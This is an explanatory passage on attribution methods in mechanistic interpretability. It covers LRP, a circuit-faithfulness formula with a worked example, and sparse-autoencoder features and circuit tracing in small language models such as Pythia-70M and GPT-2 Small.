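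LRP breaks implementation invariance, which Sundararajan and colleagues count as a weakness. Researchers can also judge LRP separately, by replacing an activation and measuring the effect. In these tests, the rules that depend on the implementation usually did better than the plain gradient.

### From components to circuits

A circuit is a group of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. Researchers can use attributions to choose the components and then test the circuit by replacing everything outside it with average values. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measure the result as

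faithfulness = [L(C) − L(∅)] / [L(M) − L(∅)]

where L is the model's performance with only the circuit intact (C), with every component replaced (∅) and with the full model (M). If these are 3.4, 1 and 4, the circuit accounts for 80% of the performance.

The number of components needed to explain a model's behaviour depends on their type. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues studied how Pythia-70M matches verbs to singular and plural subjects, they needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half of the model's performance. About 100 features from sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into simpler patterns, accounted for most of the performance. On this task, relevance patching found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, which needed ten steps for each calculation.

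Attribution doesn't always find a good circuit. *Failure by Interference* (2025) studies why language models make mistakes with matching brackets. In preliminary tests, fast approximations such as edge attribution patching, which scores connections, did not give reasonably faithful circuits, so the researchers patched the attention heads directly.

Circuit tracing, which Ameisen and others described in 2025, applies attribution to many such features. It produces a graph whose arrows show how much one feature contributes to another on the way to the output. The graph is much closer to a narrow mechanistic explanation than a list of important words is, because it includes intermediate parts and their connections.

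Individual features may be well suited to attribution because they are small. Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 features in each of two layers of GPT-2 Small, and the correlation between attribution patching and direct intervention was above 0.999 in both. But autoencoders don't reproduce a model's activity exactly. In Pythia-70M, removing the part of the residual stream that the features didn't capture severely disrupted performance. A graph made only of those features would therefore omit something the model needs, even if every arrow in it were accurate.
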